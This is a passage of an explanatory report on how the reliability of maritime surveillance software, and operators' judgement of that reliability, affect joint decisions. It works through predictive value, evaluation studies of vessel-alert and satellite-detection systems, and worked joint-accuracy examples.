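# Acting on automated advice: how its reliability, and operators' judgement of it, affect the result, with maritime surveillance as the example

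## The operator, the advice and the meaning of reliability

Human-automation teaming is work that a person and an automated system do together, with the person supervising the system, verifying its advice or carrying that advice out. On a maritime watch floor, for example, an operator follows ship traffic on a chart while software compares the movements of thousands of vessels. The software alerts the operator that a cargo ship has stopped sending its position. The operator can call the ship by radio, look for it on a satellite image, ask for a patrol aircraft, or dismiss the alert. Because the software is sometimes wrong, how well the choice turns out depends on how often such alerts are right, how often the operator believes they are right, and how the operator acts on that belief.

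Pilots work with autopilots in much the same way, as do air traffic controllers with programs that propose how to keep aircraft apart. Ship surveillance is a convenient example because there are many vessels to track and little evidence about any one of them. The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA), which runs tracking services for European governments, detected 185,943 individual vessels and 64.8 million vessel positions a day in 2024, according to EMSA's *Facts & Figures 2024*. No watch team could read that many positions, so software has to sort them first.

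### Supervising, verifying and carrying out

Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) distinguish the three roles in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* and use maritime surveillance as their example. A supervisor lets the system run and steps in when something looks wrong. Nordic Warden, a British-led system that watches for threats to undersea cables, gives some idea of the setting. According to the UK government's *Joint Expeditionary Force activates UK-led reaction system to track threats*, published in January 2025, Nordic Warden calculates the risk from each vessel that enters an area of interest. If the risk looks real, the system tracks the vessel and immediately warns partner nations and NATO allies. Staff from ten countries monitor 22 such areas from a headquarters at Northwood, near London.

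Verifying means examining each piece of advice before acting on it, for example by opening the vessel's track, calling the bridge or comparing a satellite image. Martineau and Roy (2011), in *Maritime Anomaly Detection*, a review for the Canadian defence research agency, recommend that the computer detect as many anomalies as it can, but that a human always make the final decision, using knowledge of the context that the software lacks.

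An operator who carries out advice performs the action itself. Maritime Professional's *Keeping European Shipping on the Straight & Narrow* describes how EMSA alerts the coastal authority when a satellite image shows an oil spill. The authority may then send an aircraft to check the spill and intercept the polluter. The duty officer who chooses the response verifies the advice, and the aircrew that flies to the reported position carries it out. One person may do all of this in a single watch, but the roles differ in how much chance the person has to catch an error before it has consequences.

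Whether software of this kind belongs to a "team" depends on the definition. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report from the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, allows an AI system to be a team member if it takes on roles and responsibilities and can work interdependently with the other members. *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a review of 76 empirical articles, also requires a degree of autonomy, which would probably exclude a program that only raises alerts. Strickland and colleagues use the word broadly enough to include such a program, and the choice of definition does not affect any point about reliability.

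### The data behind an alert

Much of the data the software compares comes from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), the radio system ships use to broadcast their identity, position, course and speed. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, requires AIS on ships of 300 gross tonnage and upwards on international voyages, according to its page *AIS transponders*. Because the ship sends the signal itself, its crew can falsify it or switch it off. Other vessels never broadcast. *The ocean is awash in data. The challenge is seeing what matters*, a sponsored article in Grist, reports that the non-profit Global Fishing Watch found in 2024 that 75 percent of industrial fishing vessels had no public track.

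Radar does not need the crew's cooperation, but its contacts have a margin of error and its range is limited to the line of sight. Satellite images fill part of the gap, since they can show ships that send no signal. Software merges these sources and looks for conflicts between them. Martineau and Roy point out that if a ship's AIS position does not match the bearing of its transmitter, someone may be forging the signal.

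EMSA's own software, in service since 2015, looks for particular behaviours in the merged data. EMSA's *Automated Behaviour Monitoring* (2024) gives the number of algorithms as 50 and lists behaviours including drifting, a sudden change of speed or heading, a meeting of two ships at sea and a falsified position. A user picks the behaviour, marks out the area, names the recipients and chooses whether the alert reaches them on screen, by email or directly in a national system. The alert arrives within about fifteen minutes. Recipients include coast guards, navies, police, fisheries and border authorities, and traffic-monitoring centres such as vessel traffic services (VTS), which are shore stations that monitor and inform ships in a defined area.

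An alert of this kind identifies a behaviour but not its cause. EMSA says only that drifting or a switched-off transponder *may* indicate danger or illicit activity. Martineau and Roy note that when a ship's AIS signal stops, the transmitter may have failed, the ship may have sunk, or the crew may be hiding something. Such gaps are frequent. According to ExecutiveBiz's *Pole Star Analysts* (2026), Pole Star Defense, a company that sells vessel-tracking data, counted 266,119 gaps between January and May 2026, including 33,045 that lasted more than a week. A loaded merchant ship that loiters outside the official anchorage is just as ambiguous, because its captain may simply have arrived early and prefer not to pay harbour fees.

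### When advice counts as correct

Whether an alert is correct therefore depends on what the user is looking for. Suppose the software flags a ship as drifting, and the ship is drifting because its engine has failed, not because it is smuggling. The alert is correct for a rescue service that wants to know about drifting ships, but wrong for a customs unit that uses drifting as a sign of smuggling. Martineau and Roy find that the literature on maritime anomalies often does not clearly distinguish unusual behaviour from threatening behaviour.

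Reliability is the probability that the automation's advice is correct for a stated task under stated conditions. The definition includes the conditions because reliability can change with them. Strickland and colleagues list the environment, sensor noise and hostile interference such as cyberattacks among the causes of such changes. Reliability measured in calm, open water may not hold in a crowded strait in bad weather.

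When software is designed to raise alerts about smuggling, for example, there are four possible outcomes, because a vessel either is smuggling or is not, and the software either raises an alert or does not.

| | The vessel is smuggling | The vessel is not smuggling |
|---|---|---|
| **The software raises an alert** | *Hit.* A freighter switches off its AIS and meets another ship at night to hand over contraband. The software flags the gap in the signal. | *False alarm.* A research vessel stops in a sea lane to take measurements. The software has no record of its purpose and flags the stop. |
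| **The software stays silent** | *Miss.* A smuggler travels much faster than ships of its type normally do, but at the average speed for the route, which is the only speed the software compares. | *Correct silence.* A container ship keeps to its usual route with its AIS on and reaches port on time. |

The example of a false alarm comes from Martineau and Roy. The example of a miss is adapted from another of theirs, about a ship whose speed looks normal but is abnormal for its type.

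Let H, M, F and C stand for the numbers of hits, misses, false alarms and correct silences over some period, and N for their total. Four proportions then describe the alerts:

- The base rate, (H + M) / N, is the share of all monitored cases that are of the kind the alert exists to find.
- The hit rate, H / (H + M), is the share of real cases that trigger an alert.
- The false-alarm rate, F / (F + C), is the share of harmless cases that trigger one.
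- The predictive value, H / (H + F), is the share of alerts that are correct.

Reliability over all vessels is (H + C) / N, where H is the number of hits, C the number of correct rejections and N the number of vessels. This equals b × h + (1 − b) × (1 − f), where b is the base rate, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate. If smugglers are rare, b is close to zero and the second term makes up nearly the whole sum, so software can be right about almost every vessel while most of its alerts are false. A reliability figure is therefore hard to interpret unless its publisher states whether it covers all vessels, as this sum does, or only alerts, in which case it is the predictive value.

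### What the operator believes and does

Judged reliability is the operator's estimate of the probability that the advice is correct. It is one part of trust, which is the broader willingness to depend on the automation when uncertain. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. An operator might judge the software to be right nine times in ten and still not trust it enough to send a boarding party on its advice.

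Lee and See also give the standard account of calibrated trust, which is trust that matches what the automation can do. They call it overtrust when trust exceeds the automation's capabilities and distrust when it falls short. For the operator's estimate alone, calibration is how closely judged reliability matches actual reliability. An average can hide poor calibration. For example, software might be right 95 percent of the time in calm weather and 65 percent in storms, with calm and stormy watches equally common. An operator who always estimates 80 percent matches the average over the year but is off by 15 percentage points on every watch. In Lee and See's terms, this operator's trust lacks specificity, because it does not follow the automation's capability from one situation to the next.

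Acceptance means that the operator adopts the automation's advice in a given case. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called overreliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect or underuse "disuse". In a single decision, misuse is accepting wrong advice and disuse is rejecting correct advice. As an example of misuse, Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse comes from paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit.

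Much of the literature uses "reliance" for any use of automation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), for instance, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, which is the same pair under other names. Work on alarms needs more specific terms because silence is also a kind of advice. Compliance is acting when an alert sounds, and reliance, in the narrow sense, is refraining from one's own checks while no alert sounds. An operator can do a lot of one and little of the other. False alarms put compliance at risk, so after a run of them an operator may ignore the next alert but still assume that a silent screen means an empty sea. That reliance is dangerous when the system misses vessels.

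How well the operator can check the automation's advice depends partly on transparency, which is how far the display shows what the advice is based on. The National Academies use the related term explainability for support in understanding the logic, process, factors or reasoning behind a system's recommendations. A display that shows only "high risk" gives the operator little to check, but if it also shows when the AIS signal stopped and near which cable, the operator can look for an innocent reason.

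### From reliability to the joint result

The joint result is the accuracy, speed or harm that operator and automation produce together. Reliability affects it through a chain:

reliability → judged reliability → acceptance or checking → joint result

Operators judge the automation's reliability largely from their experience with it, and their estimates often lag behind its true reliability. Strickland and colleagues report that the more reliable operators judge the automation to be, the more likely they are to accept its advice and hand mental work over to it.

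Trust only partly determines whether operators accept advice, however. Lee and See use a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances permit. Here, an operator's judgement of reliability is a belief, trust is an attitude, and acceptance is a behaviour. An operator who trusts a system and intends to use it may not have time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. A high rate of acceptance is therefore weak evidence of high trust, and asking operators how much they trust the software cannot replace recording what they do.

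A little arithmetic shows how much the last link matters. Suppose the software answers a yes-or-no question about each vessel, so that rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one. Let r be its reliability, d the share of correct answers the operator rejects (disuse) and m the share of wrong answers the operator accepts (misuse). Then:

joint accuracy = r × (1 − d) + (1 − r) × (1 − m)

An operator who accepts every answer has d = 0 and m = 1, so the joint accuracy is r. Suppose r is 0.9, and the operator catches half of the wrong answers but also rejects one in ten of the correct ones. Out of 100 answers, the operator corrects 5 of the 10 wrong ones and rejects 9 of the 90 correct ones. The operator and the software together get 86 right, whereas the software alone would have got 90. In this simple case, checking improves accuracy only if the errors caught outnumber the correct answers rejected,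 and more reliable software leaves fewer errors to catch.

The sum gives every mistake equal weight, which a coast guard would not do. A missed smuggler and a wasted patrol flight each lower accuracy by one point, but they do different harm. An operator who lowers overall accuracy by a few points may therefore still be useful if the remaining errors are the less harmful ones.

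## Measuring how often vessel alerts are right

An operator who receives an alert needs to know its predictive value, meaning the probability that it is right, but a published evaluation may give only the software's accuracy over all vessels.

### Why one percentage is not enough

The predictive value follows from the base rate (b), the hit rate (h) and the false-alarm rate (f):

predictive value = (b × h) / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

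The numerator is the share of all cases that are real and trigger an alert. The denominator is that share plus the share of all cases that are harmless but trigger an alert.

Suppose the software examines 10,000 vessel tracks, 10 of them suspicious, with a hit rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. It flags 9 of the 10 suspicious tracks and about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Only 9 of roughly 109 alerts are correct, so the predictive value is about 8 percent. Yet its developer could truthfully claim an accuracy of 99 percent, because the software classified about 9,899 of the 10,000 tracks correctly. A program that never raised an alert would have an even higher accuracy, 99.9 percent, because it would be wrong only about the 10 suspicious tracks.

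The predictive value depends on the traffic as well as the software. The table holds the hit rate at 90 percent and varies the other two quantities.

| Suspicious tracks in 10,000 | False-alarm rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.9 | 100 | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 100 | 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |

Software with a predictive value of 48 percent on a busy smuggling route may therefore have one of 8 percent or less on a quiet coast. A better hit rate would hardly help there, because harmless traffic produces nearly all the alerts. If the software found all 10 suspicious tracks instead of 9, the predictive value would rise only from 8 to 9 percent. A lower false-alarm rate helps much more, although a stricter alert threshold usually makes the software miss more suspicious tracks.

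Papers on machine learning call the predictive value "precision" and the hit rate "recall". Skylight's *precision and recall*, a help page for users of a vessel-monitoring platform, gives the example of a model that labels a vessel as fishing when it is slowing down to enter port. Each such error lowers precision. Many papers combine the two measures into an F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). F1 does not count the cases where software correctly gives no alert, so a program that never alerts gains nothing from them. Quite different programs can have the same F1 score. Precision of 90 percent with recall of 76 percent gives an F1 of about 82 percent, and the score is the same if the two figures are swapped. The program with higher precision wastes few patrol flights but misses about a quarter of the vessels, while the one with higher recall misses few vessels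 but about a quarter of its alerts are false.

### Defining a correct alert

To measure these quantities, an evaluator has to define a correct alert, sample local traffic, including vessels without an alert, find out the truth about each sampled vessel, and report the results by condition with their uncertainty.

Whether an alert is correct depends on what the user is looking for, so the definition has to state exactly what the alert means. *DarkVesselNet* (2026), a paper on finding ships in satellite radar images, separates several claims that are easily confused. The first is that a bright object in the image is a vessel. The second is that the vessel has no plausible match among the AIS tracks. The third is that the missing match warrants a review, which is what the paper means by a dark-vessel alert. The last is that the vessel is breaking the law, which only an enforcement authority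 can establish. Each claim has its own predictive value, and each is harder to satisfy than the one before it.

Global Fishing Watch, which maps fishing from AIS and satellite data, labels all its fishing events "apparent" for this reason. In reply to an article by Hintzen and colleagues that used these events, Global Fishing Watch said that each event groups consecutive positions for display on a map and should not be expected to match a single haul of a net. The data are adequate for showing where fleets fish, but a researcher who uses them to count hauls will find errors.

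A definition can also exclude cases for which the evidence is too poor. According to *Data Caveats*, Global Fishing Watch attributes a gap in a ship's AIS signal to deliberate switching-off only if the gap lasts at least 12 hours and starts at least 50 nautical miles from shore. The gap must also start where satellites normally receive more than ten positions a day, and satellites must have picked up at least 14 positions from the ship in the preceding 12 hours. Closer to shore, a ship may just have passed out of range of a land-based receiver into an area with poor satellite reception. These conditions remove many false alarms, but they also exclude a smuggler who switches off for three hours near a beach, so that case will not appear in any count of misses.

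### Sampling the traffic and the silence

The sample should come from the waters where the software will be used, because the base rate and the false-alarm rate vary by location. It should also include a realistic share of difficult cases. *Pairing AIS with RF* (2026) evaluates a method that assigns radio detections of ships to AIS tracks. For 10,903 of its 17,081 detections, only one track was possible, so any method would have matched them correctly. Of the remaining, harder detections, the paper uses 1,236 to tune the method and reports precision on the other 4,942. If it had counted all 17,081 detections, a method that got only half of the harder ones right would have scored 82 percent.

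A sample can also lack the cases the software is meant to find. *Enhancing Maritime Domain Awareness on Inland Waterways* (2025) reports that its method linked vessels in six satellite scenes to the correct AIS records with 100 percent accuracy. Every vessel in those scenes was broadcasting, so the result does not show whether the method would recognise one that was not.

Misses are the hardest cases to count because they are among the vessels that triggered no alert. In the worked example, about 9,891 tracks triggered no alert, and one of them is suspicious. An evaluator who inspected 300 of these tracks at random would have a 3 percent chance of finding it. Finding no misses in the sample would not show that the hit rate is high. By a common rule of thumb, when n cases contain no error, the true error rate could be as high as 3/n at 95 percent confidence. Here that is 1 percent, or 99 missed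 tracks. With 99 misses and 9 hits, the hit rate would be 8 percent instead of 90.

Evaluators can find misses more efficiently by sampling extra cases that raised no alert from groups where misses are likely, such as tracks that nearly triggered one, and then weighting the results by how common each group is. They can also create test cases with known answers. *Pairing AIS with RF* treats a random fifth of 1,022 vessels as if they had no AIS track and tests whether the method recognises that their radio signals belong to no known ship. The correct answers are certain in such a test, but ordinary ships whose tracks a researcher has hidden may not behave like ships whose crews are hiding.

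### Finding out the truth

Boarding a ship is the most direct check, but few alerts lead to a boarding. A second sensor can check more ships if it does not depend on the same signal as the first. Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar*, compared radar detections with AIS positions to estimate how many longline fishing vessels were not broadcasting. Between September 2019 and January 2020, such vessels accounted for about 35 percent of longline activity north of Madagascar, but only 10 percent near French Polynesia and Kiribati's Line Islands. A program that used only AIS would therefore miss a much larger share of the fleet in the first area, and an average of the two figures would be inaccurate for both.

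Radar images need interpretation too. *xView3-SAR* (2022), which describes a large public collection of such images, notes that people can hardly tell from an image how long a vessel is or whether it is a fishing vessel. Its labels combine AIS data, an algorithm that matches AIS to radar, and verification by expert analysts. For a ship that does not broadcast AIS, the label depends only on the image and the analyst.

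The standard of proof alone can change the measured accuracy. *In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection applied to the maritime domain* (2026) tested onboard satellite software that recognises the same vessel in two successive images, using three pairs of images with 242 vessel data points. Precision and recall both exceeded 0.80 for all but one pair when a match needed only to look valid. Both were lower when AIS had to verify the match, especially in crowded anchorages, where one ship may take the place of another of the same type and size.

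Even when we know for certain which alerts were correct, a small sample leaves uncertainty. If 9 of 109 alerts are correct, the long-run predictive value could plausibly be between about 4 and 15 percent (a 95 percent interval). That range runs from one correct alert in 25 to one in 7, which matters when deciding how many patrol aircraft to keep ready.

### A coastguard's check of 76 alerts

In their Swedish master's thesis, *Open Data for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Surveillance*, Abghari and Kazemi (2012) carried out most of this procedure and reported where it failed. Their program compared AIS reports from the northern Baltic with the public timetables of ports and pilots. It flagged ships that, for example, arrived at the wrong time, ordered a pilot but did not use one, or made a voyage unusual for them.

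They first measured accuracy themselves. From one week in April 2012, they drew one ten-minute time slot per day and 30 vessel records from each slot, covering ferries, cargo ships and tankers. Among the 210 records they counted 17 hits, 192 correct silences, one miss and no false alarms, for an accuracy of 99 percent. Because most of the anomalies concern voyages, they had limited moored ships to half of each sample, although about 73 percent of vessels in a slot were moored. This gave them more anomalies to check but changed the base rate. By the rule of thumb above, finding no false alarms among 192 harmless records is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 1.6 percent, higher than the rate that produced 100 false alerts in the worked example.

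The Swedish Coastguard then used the program on 12 working days in April and May 2012 and evaluated 76 alerts. Officers confirmed 49 of them (64.47 percent) and rejected 20 (26.32 percent). They could not check the remaining 7 (9.21 percent), because their own databases had no corresponding data.

The two results differ so much partly because the 99 percent covers all records, most of them harmless, whereas the Coastguard looked only at alerts. But even among alerts, the share of correct ones fell from 17 out of 17 in Abghari and Kazemi's own test to 49 out of 76 in the Coastguard's. Abghari and Kazemi checked records against the program's definitions of an anomaly, using traffic data that the program had collected, so they were testing whether it applied its rules correctly. The Coastguard's sources could also reveal errors in the data. For instance, a ship sailing from Helsinki to Stockholm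 might report its arrival in Finnish local time. The program would correctly find a mismatch with the port's timetable, but the ship would not be late.

The figure of 64 percent also counts unchecked alerts as incorrect. Leaving them out gives 49 out of 69, or 71 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 59 to 80 percent. The interval assumes a random sample, but the officer chose alerts by their priority for law enforcement. Results also varied by type of alert. Among the alerts they could check, officers confirmed 19 and rejected 5 about arrival times, but confirmed only 7 and rejected 6 about unusual voyages. All three alerts about a ship using the identity of another ship moored in port were false.

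Neither result shows how well the program would find smugglers. A confirmed alert meant, for example, that a ship had arrived at an unexpected time. Such events are common (the program raised about 58 alerts a day among about 142 ships), which helps to explain why the predictive value was far above the 8 percent in the worked example. Alerts were confirmed using databases, not inspections, and the Coastguard's system drew on AIS, so a ship that broadcast a false position could have misled both that system and the program. Abghari and Kazemi also asked the officers to report anomalies that the program had missed. The Coastguard was unable to do so, so the field trial produced no hit rate.

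### Satellite detection of ships without AIS

The published figures for satellite detection also cover only part of what a watch officer wants to know. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024) is the Global Fishing Watch study that produced the estimate that about 75 percent of industrial fishing vessels have no public track. The study matched vessels detected in satellite images from 2017 to 2021 to 53 billion AIS positions. Its models identified objects with over 97 percent accuracy and distinguished fishing vessels from others with over 90 percent accuracy.

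Like any overall accuracy, these percentages depend on the mix of cases. The detection rate is more informative because Paolo and colleagues give it by vessel size. It is over 70 percent for vessels of 25 metres and over 90 percent for those of 50 metres or more, but it drops quickly below 25 metres. Global Fishing Watch acknowledges that it misses most vessels under 15 metres and does not classify objects within a kilometre of the shore, where rocks and uncertain coastlines cause false alarms. The data therefore do not cover a smuggler's speedboat close to a beach. Rough seas and an unfavourable angle to the satellite also make small vessels harder to detect. Many industrial fishing vessels are between 10 and 20 metres long, so their true number is probably well above the number detected.

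A detection without an AIS match also does not prove that a crew has switched off its transmitter. Paolo and colleagues point out that many vessels are not required to carry AIS, that satellites receive it poorly in some coastal waters, and that governments can restrict data from receivers on land. Most of the unmatched transport and energy vessels in Asia were in areas with poor reception. An officer who treated every unmatched ship as deliberately silent would therefore be wrong more often than one would expect from the 97 percent figure, but the study does not estimate how much more often.

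*Satellite Imagery and AI* (Beukema, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) describes the detection models behind Skylight, a free monitoring platform run by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). It reports F1 scores of 82.7 percent for radar images from Sentinel-1, 81 percent for optical images from Sentinel-2, and 76 percent for images from a pair of US Landsat satellites. A fourth model finds ships at night by their lights. Its developers had no large labelled collection to test it on, so they compared it with an established model on images that people had already checked.

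The correct answers used in these tests come largely from people's interpretation of the images. Maritime experts had marked 55,499 vessels in the radar images and 43,102 in the Sentinel-2 images, and the developers set aside a random part for testing where they could. Randomly chosen test images resemble the training images, so they leave new conditions untested. After the models went into service, the northern and southern lights, newly built wind turbines in the North Sea and patches of floating seaweed in the Caribbean caused false alarms.

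Beukema and colleagues reduce this risk by running each new model on fresh data for months before release, while experts look for errors. After release, they rely mainly on feedback from users. This feedback uncovers false alarms better than misses, because a patrol that finds empty water can report it, but a user seldom learns of a ship the model missed. When the developers must choose between precision and recall, they favour precision, because their users cannot afford fuel to pursue vessels that do not exist. The F1 scores do not show how much this choice lowers recall.

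### Lloyd's Register's test of Orca AI

Much higher figures come from a test of Orca AI, a system that uses cameras to help a ship's crew notice other craft. Lloyd's Register, which certifies ships, ran the test on an 828-nautical-mile voyage in the Mediterranean. According to MarineLink's *AI at Sea*, the system achieved 94 percent precision and 98.6 percent recall across 739 targets, including small craft and craft with a weak radar echo. If 739 craft were really there, the system found about 729, missed about 10 and reported about 47 that did not exist.

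The test counted any craft as a target, and craft are common along a shipping route. A watch floor has the harder task of picking out the one suspicious vessel among them. The test did not measure this, so the 94 percent cannot serve as the predictive value of a smuggling alert. The recall also depends on how the testers counted the craft present, since a boat that neither they nor the cameras noticed would be left out of the calculation. MarineLink does not give the counting method, the weather or the hours of darkness. Results from one voyage may not hold in fog or among a dense fishing fleet.

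### When nobody knows the truth

For some kinds of alert, evaluators have no confirmed cases. In *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring With Multi-Vessel Coherence and Communication-Integrity Artifact Mitigation*, Park, Cho and Son (2026) searched for signs of interference with satellite positioning in about 966 million AIS messages from 37,460 vessels in Korean waters in November and December 2024. Such interference is one cause of changing reliability at sea. Jamming can stop a ship from reporting its position, while spoofing makes it report a false one.

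Many innocent faults look like jamming or spoofing, so Park and colleagues filtered the data in steps. They removed messages from different ships with the same identity number and old messages that the network had resent. They then looked for impossible movements and unusual silences, and kept only those that several ships shared at the same time and place. About 65 percent of the vessels had at least one unusual silence, but fewer than 1 percent were involved in an event that the method classed as consistent with jamming. The method found 98 such events, plus 48 consistent with spoofing.

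The number of real interference events among the 146 is unknown. Park and colleagues state that they cannot compute precision, a false-detection rate or a miss rate, because no record confirms individual events. South Korea's military had announced jamming in the West Sea in early November, which shows that interference occurred in the period but does not confirm any particular event. The best evidence comes from single cases. On 26 December, for example, five ships southwest of Jeju Island stopped reporting for 977 seconds, while messages from 356 other ships within about 150 kilometres kept arriving. This makes a failure of the whole receiving network very unlikely, but it does not prove jamming. The method also ignores disturbances that affect only one ship, so it will miss attacks on a single vessel.

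Studies outside Korea also lack confirmed cases to check alerts against. Park and colleagues cite a review of 44 studies of AIS anomalies, none of which reported a check against confirmed interference. Interference is hard to confirm because people who jam or spoof signals do not announce it, the episodes are short, and crews may not notice or report them. Park and colleagues suggest controlled interference in designated zones, monitoring stations on land, and a standard system of incident reports like the one in aviation.

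Gocer, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Evaluation Metric for Unsupervised Learning in AIS-Based Maritime Anomaly Detection*, propose instead to score a detector without knowing the truth. Their detector repeatedly splits AIS data at random and flags the messages that end up alone after few splits, since unusual messages are easier to separate from the rest. Their Maritime Anomaly Detection Quality Index (MADQI) is the average of four components:

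- *Anomaly rate consistency* compares the share of messages that the detector flags with the share that its user told it to expect.
- *Physical plausibility* compares the high end of speeds, distances and time gaps among flagged messages with the high end among the others.
- *Score distribution separation* is the difference between the average anomaly scores of flagged and other messages, relative to the spread of all scores.
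- *Extreme case evidence* compares the longest jumps in position among flagged messages with the longest among the others.

The detector scored 80.37 percent on 500,000 messages from US waters. The four components of this result compare the detector's output with its own settings, the scores it gave, and the speeds, distances and gaps it calculated those scores from. None of them contains information about what a ship was really doing, so a detector that picks out extreme values will do well even if every extreme value has an innocent cause.

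In one of the paper's ten "extreme anomalies", a ship's position jumped 74 kilometres during a gap of just under two hours (6,864 seconds). The ship needed an average speed of 21 knots to cover that distance, and it had reported 20. It most likely sailed on normally while receivers lost its signal. Under Global Fishing Watch's 12-hour rule, the gap would not count as deliberate, but long jumps like this raise the MADQI score.

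The scaling can also hide differences between detectors. Gocer and colleagues convert each raw value Q into 1 − exp(−Q/τ), where τ is the lower quartile of the values that the same detector obtained in five parts of the test data. A value equal to its own lower quartile always becomes 0.63, whether it is good or bad. The separation component had a raw value of 5.743 and a τ of 5.687, which gave 0.636. A detector with half that separation in every part would also have half the τ, and would receive the same 0.636. The index cannot rank two detectors fairly unless the evaluator uses the same τ for both. Scaling can also raise a low value considerably. The user had told the detector to expect 0.1 percent of messages to be anomalous, but it flagged 138 out of 500,000, or less than 0.03 percent. The raw value of the consistency component was 0.433, which scaling raised to 0.907.

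An operator therefore cannot read 80.37 percent as the chance that an alert is correct. It is not a hit rate either, because nobody knows how many suspicious ships the 500,000 messages contained. Gocer and colleagues leave validation on expert-labelled data to future work. Having an expert check the 138 flagged messages would have given a first estimate of the predictive value.

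## Deciding whether the advice is reliable enough to help

Once an evaluator has measured how often the software is right, the people running the watch floor have to decide whether that is often enough to show its advice to operators. Even advice that is usually right may not help, because the result also depends on how well operators do without the software and on which advice they accept.

### Joint accuracy in a classification task

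For example, software might propose a cause for every gap in a ship's AIS signal, such as a faulty transmitter, poor satellite reception or a crew that switched the transmitter off. The operator either accepts the proposed cause or chooses another. Only one cause is right, so rejecting correct advice is always an error. An operator who rejects wrong advice still has to find the right cause among those that remain.

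Let r be the software's reliability, a the share of correct advice that the operator accepts, and b the share of wrong advice that the operator accepts. Let h be the operator's accuracy after rejecting wrong advice. A correct final answer can come about in two ways. Either the advice is correct and the operator accepts it, which happens in r × a of all cases, or the advice is wrong and the operator rejects it and finds the right cause, which happens in (1 − r) × (1 − b) × h of them. Therefore:

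joint accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × (1 − b) × h

When there are only two possible answers, an operator who rejects the wrong one is left with the right one, so h is 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier one for yes-or-no questions.

Suppose an operator working alone is right 80 percent of the time. With the software, the operator accepts 90 percent of correct advice and 50 percent of wrong advice, and after rejecting wrong advice finds the right cause 80 percent of the time. If the software is right in 90 of 100 cases, the operator accepts 81 of the correct answers, rejects 5 of the 10 wrong ones and finds the right cause in 4 of those 5, for a total of 85 right. The table repeats the calculation for less reliable software.

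| Automation alone | Operator alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 85% |
| 75% | 80% | 77.5% |
| 60% | 80% | 70% |

In the best case the advice raises the operator's accuracy from 80 to 85 percent, but the software alone would have scored 90 percent. In the other two cases the operator would be more accurate with the software switched off. With these values, the joint accuracy is exactly halfway between the operator's 80 percent and the software's reliability, so the two together can never be more accurate than the better of them alone.

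The example keeps a, b and h fixed while r changes, although operators tend to accept less advice from software they judge less reliable. Also, h may differ from the operator's accuracy when working alone. If poor data caused the software's error, the same data may mislead the operator, which would lower h.

### The value of telling right advice from wrong

The halfway result depends on b, the share of wrong advice that gets past the operator. The next table keeps a at 90 percent and h at 80 percent and varies b.

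| Wrong advice accepted (b) | Joint accuracy at r = 90% | At r = 75% | At r = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81.8% | 69.5% | 57.2% |
| 50% | 85% | 77.5% | 70% |
| 20% | 87.4% | 83.5% | 79.6% |
| 0% | 89% | 87.5% | 86% |

In the top row, the operator accepts wrong advice as readily as correct advice, so checking is no better than rejecting one answer in ten at random. In the third row, the operator catches four errors in five. With software that is right 75 percent of the time, this operator is right 83.5 percent of the time, better than either could do alone. Software that is less accurate than the operator can therefore still help if the operator can recognise its errors.

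Better discrimination is worth more when there are more errors to catch. Lowering b from 50 to 20 percent adds 9.6 percentage points at a reliability of 60 percent but only 2.4 points at 90 percent. At 90 percent reliability, this operator cannot beat the software even by catching every error. Out of 100 cases, the operator loses 9 correct answers by rejecting them and can repair at most 8 of the 10 wrong ones. An operator who catches half of the errors would have to reject fewer than 4 of the 90 correct answers to beat the software.

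To lower b without lowering a, the operator needs evidence the software did not use, such as a satellite image or a radio call.

### When errors do unequal harm

Weighting each kind of error by the harm it does can change the result of the comparison. Suppose 1,000 vessels pass through an area, 50 of them carry contraband, and a patrol goes out to every vessel that the operator or the software judges suspicious. The table gives invented but plausible results and expresses the total harm in wasted patrols.

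| | Missed smugglers | Wasted patrols | Accuracy | Harm if one miss equals 5 wasted patrols | Harm if one miss equals 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 20 | 20 | 96.0% | 120 | 420 |
| Automation alone | 10 | 76 | 91.4% | 126 | 276 |
| Both together | 14 | 30 | 95.6% | 100 | 310 |

The operator alone is the most accurate, but does the least harm only if a missed smuggler is hardly worse than a wasted patrol. If a miss is as bad as 5 wasted patrols, the operator and automation together do the least harm, because the operator dismisses most of the false alarms but misses 4 more smugglers than the automation alone. If a miss is as bad as 20 wasted patrols, those 4 misses outweigh the patrols saved, and the automation alone does best. It overtakes the combination at 11.5 wasted patrols per miss. A coast guard therefore has to estimate how bad a miss is relative to a wasted patrol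 before it can say whether the software helps.

### The 70 percent threshold

Papers on automation often cite 70 percent as the reliability below which advice stops being useful. The figure comes from a 2007 synthesis by Wickens and Dixon. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) describe how Wickens and Dixon obtained the figure, and then test it, in *Separation Management*, a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

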